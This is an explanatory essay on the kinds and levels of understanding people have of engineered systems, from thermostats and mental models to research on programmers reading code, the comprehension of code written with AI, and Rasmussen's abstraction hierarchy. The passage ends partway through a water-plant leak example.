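# Kinds and levels of understanding an engineered system

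## What it can mean to understand a machine

People who use, repair, design or inspect an engineered system need to know different things about it. There are at least four kinds of understanding: knowing what a system does, how it works, why its makers designed it that way, and how to change it safely. A person can have one kind without another, even for a machine with a single dial. Psychologists of programming, human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines), philosophers, sociologists and security evaluators have each drawn similar distinctions, mostly without referring to one another.

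### Four questions about a thermostat

A room thermostat set to 20 °C might switch the heating on when the air cools to 19.5 °C and off when it warms to 20.5 °C. Half a degree on either side is an ordinary margin, and ESPHome's *Thermostat Climate Controller*, the documentation for a home heating and cooling controller, lists it as the default.

The thermostat holds the room near 20 °C, with a small drift up and down. How it does this depends on the model. In an old mechanical one, a strip of two metals bends as it warms, because one metal expands more than the other, and the bending pulls an electrical contact open. A small magnet holds the contact shut until the strip pulls hard enough to break away, and the strip must then cool some way before the magnet can pull the contact shut again. The boiler therefore switches off at a higher temperature than it switches on. In a digital thermostat,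 a program compares the sensor's reading with two stored numbers and does not switch the boiler on or off while the reading lies between them.

Without a gap between the on and off temperatures, the boiler would start whenever the air fell slightly below 20 °C and stop a moment later, all day long. Google explains on a help page for its thermostats that the built-in delay protects heating systems from wear, since they have moving parts. Reasons like this for choosing one design over another make up a system's design rationale. They don't follow from the thermostat's purpose alone, and someone who knew only that the device exists to keep the room at 20 °C would think the gap was a defect.

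Such a person might well narrow the gap to 0.1 degrees. In an invented but plausible example, the room warms by 3 °C an hour with the heating on and cools by 1 °C an hour with it off. With a gap of *g* degrees, one full cycle then lasts *g*/3 + *g* hours. A gap of 1 degree gives 20 minutes on and 60 minutes off, or 18 boiler starts a day. A gap of 0.1 gives 2 minutes on and 6 off, or 180 starts. The heating still runs for a quarter of the day and the room temperature is steadier, so the change looks like an improvement to someone sitting in the room. (In a real house, radiators stay hot after the boiler stops, which lengthens the cycle, so the rise in starts would be less than tenfold.) Heating engineers call such frequent starting and stopping short cycling. Enki's *Set the Hysteresis Threshold of Your Thermostat*, a support page for one such product, advises against any threshold below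 0.5 °C, even though the device may accept 0.1, because frequent starts cause early wear and raise consumption, as starting up takes the most energy.

Each kind of understanding has a test that a person could fail:

| Kind of understanding | A test |
|---|---|
| What it does | Predict the room temperature and the fuel bill if someone turns the dial down to 16 °C every night. |
| How it works | Explain step by step how a cooling room starts the boiler, then say what happens if the magnet falls off. |
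| Why it was designed that way | Say what the gap prevents, and name another feature that would prevent it too. |
| How to change it safely | Make the room steadier without exceeding the number of starts the boiler can stand. |

### Black boxes and mental models

A person can learn to predict the thermostat's behaviour without opening its case. Engineers call a system a black box when they study it only through its inputs and outputs. The term comes from electrical engineering, where the problem was to work out what one could about a sealed box from its terminals alone. An observer who logged the air temperature and the boiler would find that at 20 °C the heating is sometimes on and sometimes off. If the observer also noted which temperature limit the air had reached last, they could predict whether the heating was on, and could infer that something in the box preserves that fact. But a magnet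 and a stored digit would produce the same record, so behaviour narrows down the possible mechanisms without identifying one.

People who use a black box still form a mental model of it, an internal picture of how it works that they use to explain and predict what it does. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Kempton (1986) describes two mental models of the thermostat that he found among Michigan residents. Some people thought the thermostat turns the furnace on and off according to the room's temperature, which is roughly what engineers believe. Others thought it works like a valve, so that a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. One informant, Bill, compared it to the gas pedal of a car. From small samples in Michigan, Wales and Massachusetts, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

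The valve theory is wrong about the mechanism but works fairly well in daily life. People who hold it expect a higher setting to use more fuel, and it does, though the reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. They also expect to turn the dial up in very cold weather, which is sensible in many houses because of draughts and uneven heating. One informant's husband, who held the switch theory, wrongly concluded that turning the heating down at night saves nothing, because the furnace must then warm the whole house up again. He was right about the switch but had no notion of heat loss. On the tests above, he would get the mechanism right and the fuel bill wrong, the opposite of someone who holds the valve theory.

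Kempton had less evidence about how the theories guide behaviour. Automatic recorders in 26 New Jersey houses showed one family moving the dial almost every hour they were awake, as people would if they thought they were balancing a flow of heat by hand. But he had not interviewed that family, and he noted that a quarrel over the right temperature could produce the same pattern.

Researchers have found "mental model" hard to define. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed the term's uses and proposed defining mental models by their function, as the mechanisms by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and its present state, and predict its future states. They conceded that this hardly separates a mental model from knowledge in general. The definition covers why a system exists, which for a thermostat is to keep a room comfortable.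 It does not separately cover why the system has this design when another would have served the same purpose, which is what the question about the gap concerns.

Rouse and Morris also warned that investigators will never be able to see the models in people's heads completely. People are also unreliable judges of their own models. Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats and then produced a complete theory, with predictions and operating rules. More often, people overestimate what they understand. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how 41 devices work. The average rating was 5.37 among students who saw each device whole and 4.22 among those who saw it with its parts exposed. The students were assigned to the pictures at random, so the two groups presumably knew about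 the same amount. A second experiment replaced the pictures with true-or-false questions about either mechanism or use, and again found lower ratings after questions about mechanism. Zemla and Corral conclude that people partly mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing its mechanism.

Self-ratings are not an adequate test of whether someone understands how a machine works. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a stricter test devised by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rate their understanding, write out a causal chain step by step, answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, and then rate themselves again. The second rating tends to be lower. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for procedures such as cooking pasta.

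### From operating to changing

Nearly everyone uses a telephone without knowing how the network works, so it is unclear how much an operator loses by not knowing a machine's mechanism. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested this with 40 people, who had to make one light flash on a panel of switches, buttons and lights. Half the participants learned ten procedures by rote, some for normal running and some for malfunctions. The other half first studied a diagram of the inside of the device, which presented it as a weapon from *Star Trek* with energy flowing through a booster into either of two accumulators, and then learned the same ten procedures.

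Both groups could work the panel, the rote group correctly on 67% of the test trials and the diagram group on 80%. The gap widened when the experimenters asked them to shorten the procedures, four of which contained needless steps. The rote group's share of correct trials fell from 70% to 60%, then recovered a week later when nobody was asking for shortcuts. The diagram group stayed above 80%, and after a week it took a shortcut 48% of the time when one was available, compared with 16% for the rote group. Cutting a step from a procedure is a smaller change than altering the machine, but it carries the same risk, because someone who does not know what a step is for cannot tell whether it can be removed.

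Learning the diagram took about 19 minutes but saved only about 13 minutes in learning the procedures. The diagram group was also more likely to conclude wrongly that the device could not work and never press the firing button.

A person can understand the mechanism without knowing the design rationale. Someone could draw the strip and the magnet accurately and still mistake the gap for slack in a cheap part. Similarly, the digital version's program contains the numbers 19.5 and 20.5, but no explanation of them unless a programmer has left a comment.

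Knowing that the gap protects the boiler is enough to stop a person from removing it, but not to choose between 0.8 and 0.4 degrees. That choice depends on how fast the room warms and cools, how many starts this boiler can stand, and whether some other part already guards against short cycling. An example ESPHome configuration for an air conditioner has timers that keep the machine on or off for at least 300 seconds at a time. A narrow gap would do much less harm to a boiler with a similar timer, but could wear the boiler out if there were no timer or an owner had deleted it as redundant.

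### Knowing that and knowing how

A person who knows the reasons, and every other relevant fact, may still fail to make a good change. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in his 1945 address *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946), distinguished knowing facts from being able to do something well. He imagined a clever chess player who passes on every rule and tactical maxim to a stupid opponent. The opponent memorises them and recites them on demand, but may still play badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how cannot be a matter of knowing more truths.

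In English, "knowing how" can refer to either of two kinds of knowledge that Ryle distinguished. Knowing *how a thermostat works* is what he called "knowing that", since it means knowing facts, such as that the strip bends and the magnet holds. Knowing *how to change it safely* is a skill, which he called "knowing how". A heating engineer may set the gap well from long habit without being able to say what guided the choice, while an apprentice who can explain short cycling may set it badly.

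Some philosophers, called intellectualists, deny that knowing how and knowing that are different in kind. They hold that knowing how to do something is knowing the fact that a certain way of doing it is a way to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the standard counterexample. A swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that this is a way the beginner could swim too. The beginner now knows this fact but still doesn't know how to swim. Intellectualists usually reply that the beginner knows the fact only by observation and lacks a "practical" way of grasping it. Critics find that notion obscure or suspect that it presupposes know-how. For technology in particular, Norström's *Knowing how, knowing that, knowing technology* (2015) argues for keeping Ryle's distinction, partly because it is hard to explain on the intellectualist account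 how people acquire technical skill through training.

The dispute matters less for testing than one might expect, because both camps agree that the beginner cannot swim. To find out whether someone can change a machine safely, an examiner has to set them a change to make and check the result. Good answers to questions are some evidence of this ability, but the chess player could also have given good answers.

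### Kinds and levels

The four kinds of understanding answer different questions, while levels are coarser and finer answers to the same question. Asked how the thermostat works, one person may say that it is a switch that responds to heat, another may describe the strip and the magnet, and a metallurgist may give the rates at which the two metals expand. The metallurgist could continue down to the atoms without mentioning wear on the boiler, which is the reason for the gap. That reason can also be given at different levels, from "to stop constant switching" to a figure for how much each start shortens the boiler's life.

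The term "deep" understanding tends to blur kinds and levels, since it can mean answers to more questions or more detail on one. More detail is not always more useful. The diagram that helped people with the control panel was shallow. It did not explain how a booster or an accumulator works, and the energy was fictional. Kieras and Bovair argued that such a model helps when people can infer the operating steps from it, and that its depth matters far less.

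### Ten cases

These distinctions have become pressing because AI systems now write much of the code that companies use to build new AI systems. An engineer who designs a system gains much of all four kinds of understanding by doing so. Someone who approves a design that a machine produced has to get them another way or decide which to do without. Ten cases, most of them older than this problem, are relevant to that choice: programmers reading unfamiliar code; operators of a simulated water plant; a microprocessor, alongside two machine-made designs; the walkways of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City; a compiler, which translates source code so that a computer can run it; a laser that other laboratories tried to build; the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island; the loss of Air France flight 447; the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of products; and the AI research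 that AI systems carried out in 2026.

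## Programmers reading code, from 1987 to code written with AI

A programmer changing someone else's program can read every instruction in it, so the mechanism is visible, unlike the magnet inside a thermostat. Readers still differ greatly in what they understand from the code. This matters because, by an estimate from the 1980s, professional programmers spent more than half their time maintaining existing programs, most of which other people had written. Psychologists studied the problem by treating a program as a text and borrowing from research on how people read stories and instructions.

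### Two models of one program

This invented program of ten lines works through a library's overdue loans:

```
 1  fines = 0
 2  blocked = []
 3  for loan in overdue_loans:
 4      days = today - loan.due_date
 5      if days > 3:
 6          fines = fines + 0.20 * days
 7          if days > 30:
 8              blocked.append(loan.member)
 9  print(fines)
10  print(blocked)
```

Lines 1 and 2 set the total to zero and create an empty list. The program then takes each loan in turn and works out how many days late it is. If the loan is no more than three days late, the program skips to the next one. Otherwise, line 6 adds 20 cents a day to the total. If the book is more than 30 days late, the program also adds the member to the list. At the end, it prints the total and the list.

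A reader's program model is a picture of the program as code, made up of its operations and the order in which they run. With it, the reader can tell, for example, that line 8 never runs for a loan if the program skipped line 6 for that loan, because line 8 is inside the block that line 5 opens. A programmer could work this out even if every name in the program were a single letter.

The situation model is an understanding of what the program does in the world it serves, here one of members, books and rules about lateness. Someone with this model knows, for example, that a member whose book is two days late owes nothing, because the library allows three days' grace. A librarian may know this without having seen the code.

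A reader needs both models to answer some questions. Line 6 multiplies by the full number of days late, so the fine for a book that is four days late is 80 cents. A reader who has "three days' grace" in mind might expect a fine for only one day. Either the library has a harsh rule or the programmer made a mistake, and the reader would have to ask someone at the library to find out which.

Roughly, the program model covers how a program works and the situation model covers what it does. Neither covers why the limit is three days rather than two. That reason is part of the design rationale, which is not recorded in the code.

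The distinction comes from a theory of reading that Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch published in 1983. They proposed that a reader forms two linked representations. The textbase represents the text itself, from its wording and individual statements up to a condensed outline. The situation model represents what the text is about. Someone can recite the assembly instructions for a bookshelf in order without knowing what the finished shelf looks like. In *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986), the psychologist Pennington used the theory to explain how programmers read code. The article version of this report appeared in the journal *Cognitive Psychology* in 1987. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, a 1995 survey by von Mayrhauser and Vans, calls the programmer's counterpart of the textbase the "program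 model".

### Eighty programmers, fifteen lines at a time

Pennington began with a narrower question about how programmers organise a program in memory. Structured programming builds programs from a few standard blocks, namely sequences of steps, loops that repeat steps, and conditions that choose between them. Its advocates expected memory to follow these blocks. Other researchers expected memory to follow plans, the stock patterns programmers use to reach common goals, such as keeping a running total. In the library program, line 1 belongs with line 2 if memory follows blocks, because they are neighbouring steps in one sequence, but with line 6 if memory follows plans, because lines 1 and 6 together keep the running total of fines.

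The participants were 80 professional programmers with an average of about ten years' experience. Half worked in COBOL, a language for business data, and half in FORTRAN, a language for scientific calculation. Pennington took eight fragments from programs in use at Chicago-area installations and trimmed each to 15 lines. Participants studied a fragment for three 90-second periods. After each period they answered yes-or-no questions about it, and after the first two they also typed as much of the code as they could remember.

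The third period ended with a recognition test. Lines of code appeared one at a time, and participants pressed a key to show whether each line had been in the fragment. People usually recognise an item faster if they have just seen another that lies close to it in memory, an effect called priming. Pennington arranged the test so that some lines immediately followed a line from the same block and others a line from the same plan.

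Participants recognised a line 105 milliseconds faster, on average, when it followed one from the same block. The advantage was 237 milliseconds among the quarter with the best comprehension scores. Both differences are small compared with the average answer time of 2.67 seconds. The evidence that the effect would hold for other lines of code (p < .06) is a little weaker than the evidence that it would hold for other programmers (p < .04).

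Answers to the 48 comprehension questions, which were of five types, supported the same conclusion. The examples here paraphrase questions about a fragment that computes the average size of clients' orders.

| What the question concerned | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A single operation | Does the order total start at zero? | 15% |
| Control flow (the order in which steps run) | Does the client count include the last record in the file? | 21% |
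| Data flow (what happens to each quantity) | Does the client count affect the average for active clients? | 28% |
| State (what holds at a given moment) | When the program reaches its exit, does the record number have a known value? | 30% |
| Function (what the program achieves) | Does the program compute an average? | 34% |

Guessing would produce 50% wrong answers, so 34% is a poor result for professionals who had only 15 lines to read. To see that a program computes an average, a reader has to connect a line that sets a total to zero, a line inside a loop that adds to it and a later line that divides it, all in different blocks. Pennington concluded that readers work from the bottom up, first dividing the text into blocks and only later, if at all, connecting the blocks to work out what they are for.

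The programmers who understood most had also paid attention to the mechanics. They did much better than the others on function, and they showed the strongest tendency to remember code by block. Results also varied by language. COBOL programmers had particular trouble with function, while FORTRAN programmers found it easier than data flow. In COBOL, the steps of a loop often appear away from the line that starts it, so the order of the text doesn't reliably show the order in which the steps run. Pennington suggested that trouble following the sequence delays understanding of the purpose, but called this tentative because the two groups of programmers also differed in other ways.

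### A longer program and a change to make

A 15-line fragment without context might push any reader towards mechanics. For a second study, Pennington invited back 40 of the 80 programmers, those in the top and bottom quarters by score, and gave them a complete 200-line program. A Chicago firm used the program when designing industrial plants, to track the space for wiring in a building and the cables assigned to that space. The cover story was that a colleague was about to go on holiday and an urgent change had come up. Participants had 45 minutes to study the program, half of them thinking aloud. They then typed a summary and answered 20 questions from memory. Next they had 30 minutes to make the program produce an extra output file and a list of exceptions, and then they wrote another summary and answered 20 more questions.

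After the 45 minutes of study, the results resembled those for the short fragments. Participants made the fewest errors on control flow, slightly more on data flow, and still more on function and state. In their summaries, 57% of statements described procedures, 30% described data and 13% described function. One programmer recounted how the program reads a file, compares it with the previous record and then searches a table. Another wrote that it computes the area for cable access throughout a building. Most statements about function mentioned real objects such as cables, while most statements about procedure mentioned files and searches. To explain this pattern, Pennington drew on van Dijk and Kintsch's idea of a situation model. A program's purpose may be easier to understand in terms of the real objects it deals with, and readers need a situation model to think about the program that way.

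The order of difficulty changed after participants modified the program. They now made the fewest errors on data flow and function, and more on control flow. The shift was larger among those who thought aloud, although they had no more time than the silent group, so Pennington inferred that what people do with a program matters as well as how long they spend on it. The study had no group that spent the last 30 minutes only reading, which would have made a cleaner comparison. Pennington analysed the answers and summaries rather than the quality of the changes, so the results show how changing a program affects what someone understands of it, but not which kind of understanding leads to a good change.

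Error rates were high throughout. After the first 45 minutes, the better half of the group got about 40% of questions wrong and the weaker half about 60%, corrected for guessing. Unlike programmers at work, they could not look at the code while answering. Pennington thought the errors would be more concerning if the people who made so many were also confident. The study did not measure confidence, but some of those who thought aloud seemed confident, much like the students who overrated their knowledge of everyday devices.

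### The best readers moved between code and cables

In a final report on the project, *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986), Pennington used the think-aloud recordings to compare the strongest and weakest readers. All were experienced professionals, so years in the job could not explain the difference. The strongest moved back and forth between the "program world" of instructions and data and the "domain world" of cables and buildings. After working out a procedure, they stopped to restate it in terms of cables. If the result made no sense, they went back to the code to find their mistake. They also worked in the other direction, using ideas about the building to predict what they would find in the code and then checking whether it was there.

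The weakest readers tended to concentrate on either the code or its purpose. Some followed the listing in great detail but seldom asked why the program needed a given step, and they later drew wrong conclusions about its purpose. Others guessed the purpose from a variable name or a single action, and in a few cases came up with fanciful stories. In the library example, a reader of the second kind would see "days > 3", think of a grace period and never notice that line 6 charges for all four days.

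The weakest readers also wrote vaguer summaries. Vague statements, such as that the program reads and writes a lot of files, made up 30% of what they wrote and 14% of what the strongest readers wrote. But the recordings covered only 20 programmers from the two ends of the scale, and Pennington had not finished analysing them. People may move easily between code and cables because they already understand both, so the study doesn't show that a weak reader would improve by copying the habit.

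### Working down from the purpose

Other researchers thought that programmers start from a purpose and work down to the code. Von Mayrhauser and Vans compare several of these accounts. Ruven Brooks held that a reader begins with a general hypothesis about what a program does, perhaps based on its title, and refines it into smaller hypotheses until they match particular lines. To get from a stock-control problem to code, the reader draws on knowledge of inventories, accounting, mathematics and the programming language. Details in the code called "beacons" help to confirm a guess. For example, if two values are swapped inside a loop, the program is probably sorting something. A hypothesis can fail because the reader cannot find code to support it, because one piece of code fits two hypotheses, or because some code remains unexplained. Brooks's evidence came from observing himself.

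Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich, working partly with Beth Adelson, found experimental evidence that plans play a role in understanding programs. Experts could supply a missing line if the program followed a familiar plan, but they did much worse on code that broke the usual conventions, such as that every line can run at some point. Someone who has often seen a running total recognises one at a glance and need not trace it. However, Pennington found evidence that such plans do not organise a reader's first memory of unfamiliar code.

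Stanley Letovsky described readers as opportunists who work from the program's goals or from its code, whichever seems more promising. A reader's mental model has a layer for the goals, a layer for the code, and links between them. A link can be missing, for example when the reader has found a line of code but doesn't know what it is for. Letovsky also sorted the guesses readers make. "What" guesses classify a thing, "how" guesses propose how the program reaches a goal, and "why" guesses concern the purpose of a function or design choice. Of the accounts in the survey, his most clearly includes design rationale, which Pennington's five types of question did not cover.

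These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different readers. Someone who has written three library systems can start from expectations, while a newcomer has few and must start from the lines of code. Von Mayrhauser and Vans therefore combined the accounts into an integrated model, which has a program model, a situation model, a top-down model of expectations about familiar kinds of program, and a store of knowledge that feeds all three. Readers may switch among the three models at any moment. For example, a programmer tracing a block of code spots a beacon for sorting, supposes that the program sorts something, and searches for the parts a sort should have. If the search turns up unfamiliar code, the programmer goes back to tracing line by line. Von Mayrhauser and Vans had watched programmers switch in this way while maintaining large systems.

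They also made the serious objection that nearly all the evidence for all the models, including Pennington's, came from small programs. They counted anything under 900 lines as small and anything over 40,000 as large, and found just one experiment on large programs and two on medium ones. Nobody can read 40,000 lines from top to bottom in 45 minutes, so someone maintaining such a system has to decide what to leave unread. We cannot learn from results on 200 lines how people make that decision or how much they lose by it. Companies seldom let their maintenance engineers take part in experiments, which is one reason the gap persisted.

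### Code that people made with AI

All these researchers studied people reading code that others had written. They had little reason to test whether programmers understood their own code, since programmers had to work out every step to write it. Once AI systems could write code on request, programmers no longer had to do this, and in 2026 several groups tested how well programmers understood the code they produced with AI.

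Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, ran an experiment at the University of Rostock with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. The experiment used three small tasks in Java: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant wrote one program by hand, made one with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of the remaining task. They learned which condition applied to a task only after reading its description, so they had no reason to read some descriptions more carefully than others. Tests checked that each finished program worked.

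The experimenter then planted four errors in each of the participant's own programs and five in a ready-made solution to the task the participant had only read about. The errors, which included numbers that were off by one, reversed conditions and a plus changed to a minus, did not stop a program from running. Participants, who had not known about this part in advance, had to find the errors while the task description was on the screen.

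| | Written by hand | Made with the chatbot | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Share of marked errors that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Average seconds per error | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Estimated seconds per error | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

The estimates account for differences between people and between tasks, and they reduce the influence of a few very slow searches. By these estimates, participants needed more than twice as long per error in unseen code as in code they had made with the chatbot. People evidently learn a good deal about code by prompting an AI for it and fitting the answer into a program. Participants were about 22% faster on code they had written by hand than on chatbot code, but this difference is less certain, since the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 38%.

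The chatbot saved time overall. Participants finished a program in 14 and a half minutes with it and in almost 25 minutes without it, and they spent only half a minute longer looking for errors in the chatbot's code than in their own. But they missed one in five errors in the chatbot's code, compared with about one in nine in their own. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done." People who kept more of the chatbot's lines, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, were slower to find errors afterwards. Oertel and colleagues treat the shortfall as a form of "cognitive debt", which is understanding that someone lacks and will need later.

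Searching for planted errors may partly test memory. Participants said they had remembered the original line for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code, compared with 34.3% in the chatbot's. By a rough calculation, they used memory to find about half of all the planted errors in handwritten programs and about a quarter in chatbot programs. People working on the chatbot's code made up much of the difference by reasoning.

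The chatbot in that experiment answered questions and supplied code for people to copy, whereas a coding agent edits the files itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half, assigned at random, had an agent. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, each student answered 12 questions that an AI model had tailored to their program, and could see only the excerpts of the program shown in the questions.

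| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this detail changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing between two snippets would give 50%, so 59% is not far above chance. Agent users remembered very little of what their programs looked like, although they had seen every change and could accept or reject it. But they did as well as chatbot users on questions about what would happen if a detail changed. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the page behaved. Students could also have worked out the answers on the spot, because the relevant snippet was on the screen.

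The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own programs without the agent. They had to add a new way of winning, colour the symbols and provide a reset button, all without breaking the old ways of winning. The two groups did about equally well. In a statistical model of the results, agent users' more complete starting programs helped them almost as much as their weaker understanding held them back. Of the 2026 experiments, this came closest to testing whether people can change a system safely, and the result is a reason not to infer that ability from a comprehension score alone.

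In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked whether people who program with AI learn the tools they are using. They randomly assigned 52 developers, most early in their careers, to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once, which none of the developers had used before. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the trial, reported average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

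InfoQ (2026) reports that developers who handed the coding over to the AI scored below 40%, while those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and more able or more curious developers may have asked better questions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), another paper on AI and skill, notes that the trial establishes a causal effect only for the average, and that the contrast between styles of use is descriptive. It is still plausible that working by hand helped, because the group without AI ran into many more errors specific to Trio, and according to The Decoder this apparently helped them to grasp how the library works. Five of the Rostock participants likewise said that their own mistakes had shown them where to look for the planted ones.

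Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested knowledge that a person could use in other programs, whereas the other two experiments tested knowledge of the program a person had just produced. Someone could know Trio well without knowing what an agent had written with it.

### Which model suffers

Pennington found that programmers reading unfamiliar code start with the instructions and reach the purpose late. Programmers writing code start with the purpose and have to construct the instructions, while someone prompting an AI system also starts with the purpose but doesn't have to construct them. The program model should therefore be affected most, and the results fit this expectation. Agent users could hardly recognise their own code, and Rostock participants remembered far fewer of the chatbot's lines than of their own.

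Agent users scored 23 points lower on the purpose questions in *(Im)Paired Programming*. This doesn't show that their situation model suffered as well, because the questions did not ask about the game. The right answer to one was that a function keeps the displayed board consistent with the stored one. Another asked how a style rule selects the parts of the page it applies to, which is general knowledge of the language. At most, the scores show that agent users had trouble connecting a piece of code with its job in the program. Pennington's strongest readers made such connections constantly, so this trouble may be more serious than forgetting how the code looked.

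Neither experiment could easily detect damage to the situation model, because participants received a complete description of what the program should do before they began. Outside a laboratory, descriptions are rarely complete, and an AI system fills in what they leave out. Suppose a librarian asks for fines with three days' grace and receives the ten-line program. The librarian tests it with a book two days late, sees no fine, and approves it. The librarian now has a false belief about what the library charges. Nobody chose that charge, and no one will notice the mistake until a member complains.

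The small size of the programs also limits the answer. The Rostock tasks each called for a single method, a named block of code that does one job, and the agent users' game logic averaged about 125 lines. Participants could reread all of it in a few minutes, which probably made the loss look smaller than it would be in a large system. On the other hand, the tests took place in the same session, when people still remembered what they had typed. Much of the advantage of handwritten code came from that memory, which would presumably fade over a few months. Which effect is larger is unknown. Two smaller studies, which Oertel and colleagues summarise, add to the uncertainty. In one, 15 people worked faster with an AI assistant on an existing program but understood it no better. The other, with 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

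Student samples may overstate the problem for experienced engineers. Among agent users in *(Im)Paired Programming*, those who already knew more about web programming understood their programs better, though they did not produce better ones. In Rostock, people who rated themselves as stronger programmers found errors faster, but among people with the same self-rating, those with more years in the profession were slightly slower. Both studies also used modest AI systems. The students' agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and the Rostock chatbot ran on a model small enough for the university to host itself. A better model leaves people fewer faults to repair, and so fewer chances to learn how the code works. Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model may also write code closer to what people expect, which would make the code easier to follow.

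The participants in all these experiments had at least asked for the code, unlike an engineer who approves code that an AI system wrote at the request of another person or AI system. The closest match to that engineer's situation is the unseen code in the Rostock experiment, where participants missed a third of the planted errors even though each program was one method long and they had a full description of its purpose.

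## Operators of a simulated water plant and the levels at which a plant can be described

The operator of a power station has to understand the plant while it is running, without being able to pause it as a programmer can stop to reread a listing. Most of what matters happens out of sight inside pipes and vessels. If something fails in a way that nobody foresaw, no written procedure will fit. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer at the Risø National Laboratory, spent decades studying what operators need to know in such situations. He found part of the answer by watching people repair electronic instruments.

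### Looking for the fault

In the 1970s Rasmussen and a colleague recorded technicians who thought aloud while they looked for faults in electronic instruments. The technicians mostly followed the signal through the instrument, checking quickly at each point whether it looked normal, until they found a part where a good signal went in and a bad one came out. An engineer might have expected them to study the symptoms, reason from circuit theory and then choose a few telling measurements. The technicians' method took more measurements but less thought, and it worked even when they knew little of the theory.

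The technicians also kept changing how they thought about the instrument. They could treat a component as an object at a certain place on a board, as an amplifier, or as part of whatever the instrument did for its user. *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis* (Amelink, 2010), a doctoral thesis on aircraft automation, reports Rasmussen's finding that formal reasoning tends to stay at one level of description, while practical reasoning about what things do moves up and down between levels. Pennington's strongest programmers moved between levels in much the same way when they went back and forth between code and cables.

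Rasmussen (1985) proposed in *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management* that people who control a complex system can organise their knowledge of it into levels of description. The scheme became known as the abstraction hierarchy and usually has five levels.

### One plant, five descriptions

Researchers have worked out the hierarchy most fully for DURESS, a computer simulation of a small water plant. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) describes a plant with two reservoirs. The operator must keep one at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while supplying as much water from each as outside users demand. Each reservoir has a heater and can draw on two feedwater streams, each with a pump and three valves. The plant responds slowly to every adjustment, and heating an empty reservoir can damage it.

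| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Holding each reservoir at its temperature and meeting the demand for water |
| Abstract function | The underlying flows and the laws they obey | Water and energy entering, staying in and leaving each reservoir |
| Generalised function | Standard jobs, whatever equipment does them | Supplying, storing and removing water; heating and cooling it |
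| Physical function | The equipment, what it does and how it is set | Pumps, valves, heaters and reservoirs |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like | The layout of the pipes and the appearance of each valve |

Each row of the table describes the whole plant, so moving down the table is different from dividing the plant into parts. Someone who divides a feedwater stream into its pump and valves gets smaller parts but stays at the level of physical function.

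Means-ends links connect the rows. For anything described at one level, the level above gives the reason for it and the level below gives the way the plant achieves it. For example, heating is a generalised function. The plant heats the water to bring energy into the reservoir, and it does so with an electric heater or some other device. The reason and the means change with the starting level. For the energy flow, the reason is the 40 °C target, and heating is one of the means.

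One thing can serve several purposes. The feedwater, for example, is colder than the reservoir, so it cools the reservoir as well as adding water. The volume depends only on the water balance, but the temperature depends on both the water and energy balances, because it depends on how much energy each litre holds. An operator who sets the temperature before adjusting the volume will therefore have to correct the temperature again, while one who sets the volume first will not. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment on a similar system in which most participants discovered this order for themselves, but only after 12 trials.

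Moving up a level in Rasmussen's hierarchy changes the question from how a thing works to what it is for, whereas the levels in the thermostat example all answer the same question in different amounts of detail.

Someone can know what a part is for without knowing the design rationale. In DURESS, either stream can supply either reservoir, so an operator who adjusts a valve for one reservoir may accidentally change the flow to the other. Separate streams would have prevented this, but a blocked pump would then cut off a reservoir. With the cross-connection, the operator can supply both from the remaining stream. The two purposes in the top row do not explain the cross-connection, so an analyst would have to add a third, such as keeping the supply going when equipment fails. Without it, someone simplifying the plant could remove the extra pipes for the same reason that a householder narrows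 the gap on a thermostat.

### How a leak reaches the top

In an example with invented figures, the warmer reservoir holds 100 litres. Each minute, 10 litres flow in at 10 °C and 10 litres flow out to users at 40 °C. Then its wall cracks and 2 litres a minute escape.

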